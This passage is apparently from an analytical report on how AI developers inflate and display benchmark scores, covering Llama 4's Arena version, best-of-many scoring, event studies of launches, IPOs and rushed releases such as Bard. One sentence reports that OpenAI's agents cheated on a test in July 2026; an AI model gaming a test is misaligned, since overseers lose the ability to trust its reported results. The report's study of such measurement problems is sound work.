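In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) listed every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they launched 139 AI models in 2025. They collected the benchmarks by hand from press releases and company blogs, excluded technical documentation, and counted minor variants of a benchmark as one. One of them then classified the benchmarks by what their creators claimed they measured, and the other two reviewed the classification.

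The announcements cited 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (39%) in only one launch. The most popular benchmark, a set of problems from the American mathematics competition AIME, appeared in 47% of announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in only 16%.

Someone comparing two launches will therefore often find scores on different tests, but the 63% figure makes comparison look harder than it is. Suppose Aster and Birch both report the same five benchmarks, and each adds five that nobody else uses. Ten of the 15 benchmarks are then used by only one developer each, yet half the scores in each announcement can be compared with the other's. In the real data, three quarters of announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge.

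A developer that picks its tests after seeing its scores can look better than it is without publishing a false number. But some of the variety in benchmarks arose because the launches included AI models for images, audio and video as well as text. The dataset covers only one year, so it can't show how often developers drop a benchmark once they fall behind on it. Benchmarks do seem to turn over quickly, since about 72% were no more than three years old. During 2025, tests of mathematics and coding became less common in announcements, while tests of AI agents became more common.

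Developers also disagree about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues report that none of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias, harmful output or security. This suggests that developers get little credit for safety in their most public displays. It isn't evidence that they neglect safety work, because they usually report such tests in the technical documents that the survey left out.

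### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released an open AI model called Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement reported that an "experimental chat version" scored 1417 on Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes. The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison at first missed that the score belonged to the experimental version, and later added a correction saying that Meta had released a different one.

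LMArena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, then published more than 2,000 of its users' comparisons. The Decoder reported that the experimental version had given long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized this version to appeal to voters. The version Meta released came 32nd.

A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores, according to Neowin. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 AI models the institute was then tracking, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

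### The best of many scores

Meta had also tested many versions before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories competing on Arena under anonymous names in early 2025. A developer that tests this way sees every score, releases the version it likes best and never has to disclose the others.

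Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. Suppose Aster submits copies of an AI model whose true score is 1200, and each measured score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. A single copy scores 1200 on average. If Aster submits two copies and publishes the higher score, it gets 1210 unless both scores are low, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average published score is 1205. With five copies, all five scores are low only one time in 32, and the average rises to about 1209.

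Real errors vary in size, so the best of many scores can be further off. The table shows the average inflation if errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, or 5 points after about four times as many votes.

| Identical copies tested | Inflation, standard deviation 10 | Inflation, standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
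| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI developer Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10, so luck alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more between identical copies nearly a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

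LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the effect of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which agrees with the last row of the table. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of comparisons instead of half. The simulations by Singh and colleagues gave much larger effects, but the sizes reported in the paper are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. By the table's arithmetic, those gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than luck in the voting produces.

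A spread this large would have to come mostly from real differences between versions. LMArena argues in its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* that picking out the best version is part of what a benchmark is for. That is fair if the voters' favourite is also the most useful version. For Llama 4, the voters' favourite was a version that Meta didn't release.

New votes reduce the part of a score that is due to luck. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes on the released model will halve the error. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), any developer may test several unreleased versions, and a score from such testing stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release. However, new votes don't remove the advantage of a version that a developer chose because it suits Arena's voters. Willison complained that LMArena's first response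 avoided this question of incentives, and that hiding the discarded scores deprives the public of useful information about how well developers are doing.

### Training on the voters' questions

Developers whose AI models appear often on Arena also learn more about what its users ask. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9%, which is close to the paper's total of 38.6% when the 8.9% that went to fully open-source models is included. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

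Past questions help developers because some are asked again. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

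| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. This looks like benchmark-specific tuning, but the evidence has two gaps. LMArena pointed out that an AI model judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have responded. MMLU also mainly tests knowledge, and a model could become much better at answering people's questions, in ways its users would value, without knowing more.

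### The few questions that still count

When most AI models answer most of a benchmark's questions correctly, a few hard ones decide the ranking. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a formal model in which the usefulness of a question is

closeness to the frontier × (1 − exposure)

Closeness is greatest when the question is about as hard as the best AI models can manage, because a question that all or none of them can answer doesn't distinguish between them. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become because it has leaked into training data or developers have trained for its format.

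On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, Aster's and Birch's models answer the same 80 correctly and fail the same 5. Of the other 15, Aster's model answers 9 correctly and Birch's answers 6, so the scores are 89 and 86. With only 15 questions separating the models, luck could easily produce this difference. If three of the questions that Birch's model failed had leaked into its training data, the companies would tie. As AI models improve, a developer has to influence fewer questions to change the ranking.

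Leaks are hard for outsiders to detect. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, had AI models answer 100 multiple-choice questions from either complete or deliberately damaged restatements. Many models did better with the damaged ones. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that fragments of a question triggered recall of the test. But the models saw only one complete restatement per question and could see several damaged ones, so some of the gain may have come from combining them.

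New hard questions are expensive because few experts can write them, and that number falls as AI models improve. Esposito and Zhang support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals who train and evaluate AI models through the company micro1. The premium over pay in their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. However, the data cover AI training in general, not the writing of benchmark questions.

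Even experts get very hard academic questions wrong. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that published evidence contradicted 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of such questions. Chemistry and biology make up about 18% of the exam, so the disputed answers are perhaps 5% of the total. That share is small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one, but it could easily decide which of two strong models ranks first. More than 60% of the launches that Baack and colleagues found citing the exam came after FutureHouse's estimate.

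Developers can also try to influence which questions a benchmark contains. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this choice can matter, using the example of two equally able AI models that each solve half of all tasks. If a test contains only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first scores 100% and the second zero. Esposito and Zhang prove that the incentive to shape a test grows with the reward for a high score. For example, if it costs Aster 10 to have tasks included that raise its score by 2 points, Aster loses 2 when each point is worth 4 and gains 2 when each point is worth 6.

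Some evidence is consistent with this. Of the benchmarks in the 2025 launches, 36 came at least partly from a developer that used them to test its own AI models, and OpenAI alone highlighted 10 of its own. More than half of the 36 dated from 2025, compared with 28% of all the benchmarks. But this may be because developers are the first to need harder tests and the best able to pay for them.

### How much of the progress is real

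If scores rose mainly through tuning and selection, AI systems would improve little at work that people pay for. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures performance on such work by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

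Anthropic published that figure at a product launch, so the index is now also a display of capability. Anthropic had good reason to choose it, since the same announcement gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only about 21%. Even that is more than eight times the best result of a year earlier. A developer could train its agents on similar projects, but an agent that learned to complete them to a professional standard would have gained a useful skill.

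Scores on other tests have risen just as much. Epoch AI lists Llama 4 Maverick at 28% on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, and 0% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The best scores to date are 95% on SimpleBench and 96% on ARC-AGI-2. Maverick was not the strongest AI model of its time, so these gaps overstate progress at the frontier, but they are far too large to come mostly from luck or a favourable choice of version.

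Nobody has measured what share of a typical score is inflation. Luck in private testing adds perhaps 10 or 20 points to an Arena score until new votes correct it, which is enough to pass several close competitors. A version Meta made for Arena's voters ranked 30 places above the one it released. Inflation can therefore easily determine who appears to be ahead at a given moment. Although displays have escalated a lot, inflation explains little of the large rise in ability since 2025.

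Neither trend shows that competition between developers is the cause. A company without rivals would still build better AI models if customers paid for them, and cheaper computing and better training methods would help. It might also inflate its scores to impress investors. A team may exaggerate its results to please its managers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cheated on a test even though they had no rival to beat.

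The timing of some releases may reflect rivalry. On November 20, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced a Google model in first place on Arena, and the next day another Google model retook the lead. Singh and colleagues infer that developers keep several versions ready. Google can't have built a new model overnight, so if it was responding to OpenAI, the response affected when Google displayed the capability but not when it developed it.

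Researchers could run a better test by comparing developers that narrowly missed first place on the leaderboard with those that narrowly won it. When two AI models are almost equally good, chance in the voting decides which ranks first. If the developers that narrowly lost went on to release new models sooner, or spent more on training, their rank would be the likely cause. Because there are so few frontier developers, researchers would need years of close finishes to detect an effect.

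## Evidence on whether displays and being first pay

A developer has a reason to compete to be first only if somebody rewards it for being first. In the payoff table for Aster and Birch, a large display was worth making when the winner took more than 8 of the 10 on offer. Nobody has measured that share for a real developer, but stock prices, sales and usage data give some idea of who responds to displays and what they respond to.

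### How an event study works

Researchers usually measure investors' reactions with an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and use this to predict the return on the day of an announcement:

predicted return = α + β × market return

Here α is the shares' usual daily gain when the market doesn't move, and β is how much they usually move when the market moves by 1%. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of stock-index rules, estimates both from the period 250 to 30 trading days before the event. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one, added up over the days around the announcement.

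Suppose Aster's publicly traded shares have an α of 0 and a β of 1.5. On the day Aster launches an AI model, the market falls 2% and its shares fall 1%. The predicted return is −3%, so the abnormal return is +2%. Investors apparently liked the launch, even though the shares fell.

The method can easily go wrong. Other news may come out on the same day. A researcher who chooses which days to study after looking at the prices may pick the ones that show an effect. Investors may also have expected the announcement. If they already gave Aster an 80% chance of a result that would raise its value by 10%, the result will add only about 2%.

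Rivals' shares can distort the prediction too. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives an example in which bad news about the chipmaker Intel raises the share price of its competitor AMD. An industry index that includes AMD then rises, so the predicted return for Intel is too high and Intel's loss looks worse than it was.

Most studies of AI launches measure what happened to companies other than the developer, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange until November 2026, and at Google or Meta an AI model is one product among many.

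### Studies of many launches

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked listed companies by how closely their shares had followed growth in AI use. They measured use with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models. In the five trading days following each of 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed those in the least exposed fifth by an average of 1.7%. Adjusting for other influences on returns cuts this to 0.9%, which is only weakly statistically significant. The response to 36 releases by other developers was smaller.

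Investors evidently treat launches by the leading developers as important news. But the companies with the highest exposure include the advertising-software firm AppLovin and the travel site Expedia, so the study provides little evidence on whether the developer behind a launch gains from it. The gap also began before release day, perhaps because news had leaked.

Two other studies have the same limitation. *OpenAI's technological announcements* (Chou, Chen and He) found that AI-related shares in Taiwan did better than those of similar companies around the time of the announcements. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found that the sharpest losses after Anthropic's announcements in early 2026 were among service vendors whose revenue the technology threatened. These results show that one developer's display can move a great deal of money between other companies.

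Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, tested whether better AI models get a bigger reaction in the bond market. Long-term US bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of a closed model and rose by about as much around the typical release of an open one. Neither the model's score on Arena nor its distance from the best model of the day clearly affected the reaction. However, the study covers 47 releases in under three years and follows yields for 15 trading days on either side of each, so an average day falls into about two of these windows. This overlap makes it hard to separate the effect of one release from that of the next. Bond yields also reflect expectations about the whole economy, so a developer could profit greatly from first place without moving them.

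### DeepSeek, and a later comparison

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open AI model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. Share prices hardly reacted until January 24 to 27, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares that reaction with the one to Kimi K3, a model released in July 2026 by Moonshot, another Chinese developer.

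| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu (Chinese developer) | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese developer) | No data | −17.1% |

These are raw returns, but we can roughly adjust Nvidia's for the fall in the market. If its β was 2 and its α was 0, the index's 1.5% fall gives a predicted return of −3% and an abnormal return of −14%. But Nvidia is part of the index. If it made up 6% of the S&P 500, its own fall accounts for about 1 of the 1.5 points that the index lost, so the other companies fell by only about 0.5%. Using their fall instead gives a predicted return of −1% and an abnormal return of −16%. Either way, the general market explains little of Nvidia's loss.

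The pattern suggests that cost was the main reason. A more capable AI model should, if anything, increase demand for chips. But OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1-preview as DeepSeek did for R1. DeepSeek also said training the underlying model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, compared with a common estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. If others could train and run AI models that cheaply, Nvidia might sell far fewer chips than investors had assumed. Later analyses questioned DeepSeek's figures, and demand didn't collapse as feared. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion in the spring of 2026.

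Ability still mattered, since a cheap but weak AI model would hardly have frightened anyone. Kimi K3 helps to separate the effects of ability and price, because it came close to the best American AI models but was not especially cheap. Running a standard set of tests cost 29% less with Kimi K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 3.4 times as much as with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had been the highest-scoring open model until then. Zhipu lost a third of its value within two trading days even though Kimi K3 was more expensive, so investors were probably reacting to ability. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that losing first place can be costly, at least for a company with little else to sell. Alibaba, which also develops open models but has a large business around them, lost 0.7%.

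Taboga warns against attributing either set of figures to a release. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies and reacting to a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Those events could explain much of Nvidia's smaller loss in July, but they are a poor explanation for Zhipu's 35% fall.

DeepSeek and Moonshot had no traded shares, so the prices don't measure what either gained. Moonshot seems to have done well. Within days of the launch, it had to stop accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. It was also reportedly planning to sell shares at a valuation of about $30 billion, 100 times its annual recurring revenue.

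### Benchmark records and company values

Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026) tests the question more directly by matching 392 record scores on 46 benchmarks, set between February 2023 and March 2026, with the share prices of five listed companies. It concludes that markets don't react to the records, but its results include statistically significant average abnormal returns of +2.4% for Google's 64 records and −1.3% for OpenAI's 169.

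Neither the conclusion nor the figures are reliable. OpenAI had no traded shares, so its records must have been paired with another company's shares, presumably those of Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. For Microsoft's own four records, the test statistic is minus infinity, which can happen only if all four returns were identical. Most likely, one launch set all four records on the same day.

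Counting several records from one launch as separate events makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. If OpenAI's 169 records came from 20 launches, the margin of error would be about 2.9 times as wide as reported. The test statistic would shrink from −3.7 to about −1.3, which chance could easily produce. Unlike OpenAI's result, Google's positive result concerns the shares of the company that set the records, but it may also count some launches more than once.

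Investors could reasonably care a lot about small changes in a developer's prospects. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated that to justify OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, its annual sales would have to rise from $24 billion to $1.32 trillion in ten years, or by about 49% a year. This assumes a discount rate of 15% and a cash margin that eventually reaches 25%. Three quarters of the value comes from cash that OpenAI would earn after those ten years.

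In Peterson's formula, lowering growth by one percentage point a year reduces OpenAI's value by about $54 billion, more than two years of its sales at the time. A display that made investors slightly more optimistic about the distant future could therefore be worth more to OpenAI's owners than all the customers it brought in. But nobody has shown that displays have that effect on long-run expectations.

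### What customers follow

Synopticon Research also reports that usage on OpenRouter shifts within two weeks of a benchmark record. That is plausible, but a record usually comes with a new product, so customers may be responding to the product rather than the score.

Price clearly matters to some customers. According to Taboga, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62% of the text on OpenRouter in January 2026 but only 23% in July, as cheaper and mostly open alternatives spread. The amount of text they processed there had still grown nearly fortyfold since January 2025. Customers had seemed much less sensitive to price a year earlier. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the text at an average of $1.86 per million tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well.

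Switching is easiest on OpenRouter, where seven in ten users buy from at least two developers, but Borri and colleagues estimate that it handles only about 2% of the world's AI use. A bank that has built an AI model into its systems and negotiated a data contract will switch more slowly. Taboga attributes much of the established companies' protection to such ties, although the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

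A large audience doesn't guarantee sales either. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, while Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, took in about $17 billion. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 to 11,900 in nine months.

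The clearest sign that customers punish a disappointing launch comes from OpenAI. Its annualized sales were about $50 billion at the end of September and had barely changed by the end of November, when they were about 20% below its internal target. That gap would put the target at about $62 billion and the shortfall at about $12 billion a year. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the stall largely to weak interest in GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest AI model. Anthropic's annualized sales grew by $10 billion in October alone. However, these customers had used the products, so they may have been rewarding capability itself rather than displays of it. They might have tried a model because of its leaderboard score, but the score evidently wasn't enough to keep them paying.

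Most evidence on whether displays attract recruits consists of anecdotes, such as Alpöge's move into AI after the release of GPT-4. Researchers would need to compare job applications and resignations before and after many launches to find out how common such moves are.

### What the stock-market plans reward

Anthropic disclosed on June 1, 2026, that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI did the same a week later, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). Daily Sabah reported that both companies were releasing new AI models every four to six weeks at the time. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Daily Sabah that even their talk of slowing down sounded like "pre-IPO marketing".

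A company about to sell shares has an unusually direct reason to impress investors. Anthropic itself sold 956 million shares at $83, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), so each extra dollar per share raised almost $1 billion more. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns 1.3% of the company, a stake worth $19.8 billion at that price, so a 10% rise in the share price would make him about $2 billion richer.

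It is much harder to tell whether any display raised the price. Reports in September put the valuation at $2 trillion. *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (Mathur, 2026) reported that by November 10, after a sell-off in AI shares, potential investors were discussing $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion. Eight days later Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It had launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and the new AI model did well in outside tests. But technology shares were recovering at the same time, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Retracts Reported $70–$80 IPO Price Range, Says Pricing Update Is Coming* noted, so the dates alone don't show how much of the increase of $200 billion or more came from the launch.

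The Riemann proof is even less suited to an event study. Alpöge published it on the second day of public trading in Anthropic's shares, so there was no earlier period from which to estimate α and β. *Anthropic researcher claims to solve Riemann maths problem with Claude* (2026), on the financial site finanzen.at, listed the shares as down 8.5% on a day when the American market also fell.

OpenAI's plans have moved in the other direction. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to expect a listing "within the next year", according to The News International's *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report* (2026). By November he had ruled out 2026. askanews' *OpenAI, Altman* reported that he told a conference that the industry faced crucial safety decisions and that some things are easier to handle in a private company. OpenAI still needs investors while it is private.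 It expects to use up about $45 billion in cash in 2026, and NTV reports that it had found only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was trying to raise.

In early December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would replace weekly users as the main measure of success and that most projects should aim to pay off within about six months, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). This could weaken the incentive for displays that nobody pays for, such as a mathematical proof, and strengthen the incentive to release saleable products quickly. Safety research that takes two years would fit badly into such a schedule. Brockman also promised to keep prioritizing safeguards, but it is too early to know how the company will weigh them against revenue.

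According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can take over the work of building better AI. Shareholders who accept this have reason to reward signs of faster progress in capability and to worry about a pause that competitors don't join.

### What scientists lose by coming second

Science offers much better data on races to be first. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when a team collected its data, when it deposited the finished structure, and how the structure scored on standard measures of quality. Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract. Projects expected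 to attract more attention drew more competitors, and teams finished them faster but produced lower-quality structures.

Competition is probably responsible for much of the link between a protein's promise and fast, poor-quality work. Promising proteins might also be harder to work on, but Hill and Stein found that the link was weaker in research groups whose scientists have less to gain from publishing first. They estimate that improving the low-quality structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

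*Scooped!*, another paper by the same researchers, measured the penalty for losing. It compared teams that had independently solved the same structure at about the same time. The teams that came out second were only 2.5% less likely to publish than those that came out first, but they were 18% less likely to appear in a leading journal, and their papers received about a fifth fewer citations. If the winner's paper gets 100 citations and the loser's gets 80, the loser has about 45% of the total.

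The larger the penalty for coming second, the more a team should hurry. Suppose a paper is worth 100 if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, and each month of extra work carries a 5% risk that a rival will publish first. The risk from another month then lowers the paper's expected value by 1, so the month is worthwhile if the work adds more than that. If coming second were worth nothing, the expected loss would be 5, and the team would stop much sooner. Hill and Stein's survey suggests that structural biologists overestimate this penalty, which would make them rush more than is in their own interest.

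AI developers may make the same mistake, and believing that second place is worthless is enough to cause a race. OpenAI was still selling $50 billion a year after a disappointing launch, but Zhipu's shareholders lost much more than a fifth of the value of their shares. The penalty for an AI developer probably depends on what else it has to sell, and there are too few frontier developers to estimate an average as Hill and Stein could.

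Their finding about quality supports the claim that safety suffers, but only by analogy. An AI system released too early may do irreversible harm, whereas a poor protein structure can be redone. Customers can also tell within weeks that an AI model writes bad code, and OpenAI's flat sales suggest that they act on it. But they are much less likely to notice that the model's developer skipped a month of safety tests.

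## Case reports of rival launches and demonstrations

Customers may not notice that a developer has skipped safety tests, but employees and journalists sometimes do. Their accounts of particular launches can also show whether the developer hurried because of a rival. A launch or demonstration is probably a response to a rival's move if it passes three tests:

- The developer acted after it knew about the rival's move.
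- It acted earlier than it had planned, or showed something larger.
- It gave something up to do so, such as money, another project or time for testing.

Suppose Birch plans a launch for June 30, and Aster launches on June 20. If Birch then drops nine days of testing to launch on June 21, its launch passes all three tests. If Birch had planned June 21 all along, its launch passes only the first, and Aster's launch may not have affected it.

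The first test is easy to pass, because some rival has nearly always launched something recently. The second is hard to apply, because outsiders rarely know a company's plans, and a company that has rushed has reason to deny it. Passing the third is evidence of harm to safety only if what the developer gave up was safety work.

### How often launches coincide by chance

There are five main American developers, so each has four rivals. Suppose each launches something every 35 days on average, at random times. Daily Sabah reported about that frequency for Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. The chance that a particular rival launches in the 24 hours before or after a given launch is 2 in 35. The chance that at least one of the four does is

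1 − (33/35)⁴ ≈ 0.21

About one launch in five would therefore fall within a day of a rival's even if the developers ignored each other completely.

Launches may now be more frequent. According to NDTV, the leading American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12 AI models in September 2026, and ten Chinese companies launched 16 more. Twelve a month from five developers is about one each every two weeks, although developers often release several models together.

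| Average time between one developer's launches | Chance of a rival's launch within a day | Chance of a rival's launch within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 13% | 0.6% |
| 35 days | 21% | 1% |
| 15 days | 44% | 2% |

The figures in the last column are too low, because companies rarely launch products at night or on a Sunday. If all five companies launched only on weekdays and within the same four hours of the day, each launch would have about a 7% chance of falling within an hour of a rival's at the 35-day rate. Nearly two such pairs a year would then occur by chance.

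Launches can also cluster for reasons other than rivalry. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to, according to a company statement that Willison quotes. The general launch in July came close to launches by Anthropic and SpaceX, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic’s Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes* reported that its date depended on government approval. In April, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a preview of its V4 model one day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. AI Central's *A week of new models* describes V4 as long-anticipated, and DeepSeek could not have trained it in a day, so OpenAI's release could have affected only the timing of the preview.

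### ChatGPT and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's leaders declared a "code red" by December and announced their own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. The public could use Bard from March. Google was clearly reacting to ChatGPT, so this case passes the first test.

It is less certain that Google launched Bard early. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* mentions speculation about a May release but treats the original timetable as unknown. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, said that Google had hesitated because it didn't think Bard was ready to be a product. In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "in a different world" the company would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot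 Too*. He may have meant that Google hurried, but if he was counting from the release of ChatGPT, he was describing when Bard actually came out.

There is much better evidence of what Google gave up. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Google scored new products for readiness in several categories. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance there, told a meeting that 80% or 85% on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough to launch a product, instead of 99%. Child safety still required 100%. In February 2023 an employee posted a message, seen by nearly 7,000 colleagues, pleading with Google not to launch Bard. The next month, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled team members who had judged that Bard was not ready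 and could cause harm.

Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added risks to the team's list and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Some of the ethics staff's troubles also predated ChatGPT, since Google had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team in 2020 and 2021. Still, Google lowered a standard for launches within weeks of a rival's success, and its governance lead said the purpose was to release products faster.

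Google's research changed too. Pichai said that the company combined its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and started work on Gemini. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, engineers had found it hard to get access to Google's most advanced AI models. Google might have made these changes anyway, but probably not as quickly. However, ChatGPT was a popular product that threatened Google's search business, so Google would have had reason to respond even if nobody rewarded displays of capability as such.

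Three years later the roles were reversed, as Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11. Telecomlive's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2, response to Google’s model that wowed tech CEOs* cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had brought the launch forward from later in December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had set the date. According to Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished building it before the code red.

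OpenAI could have built the model on its normal schedule and still released it a week or two early. It did delay work on several other products to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. Simo said on launch day that GPT-5.2 was better than its predecessors on almost every measure of safety, but this was the company's claim about its own product.

### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42. The Olympiad takes place every July, and companies that try its problems get their results at about the same time, so a cluster of announcements is not in itself evidence of rivalry.

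Reuters reported that the organizers had asked the companies working with them to wait until July 28 to publish. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) noted that Google had officially entered and OpenAI had not. OpenAI announced its score on July 19, shortly after the closing ceremony, and Google followed on July 21.

Google's announcement came after OpenAI's and a week before the agreed date of July 28, so it passes the first two tests. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* attributes Google's change of date to OpenAI's announcement and adds that another company, Harmonic, kept to the agreed date. The article is a repost and not a strong source, but the dates support its account. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said only that the organizers had now given permission, which they may have done because OpenAI had already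 published. Google gave up almost nothing by announcing early, because the olympiad's graders had already certified its result.

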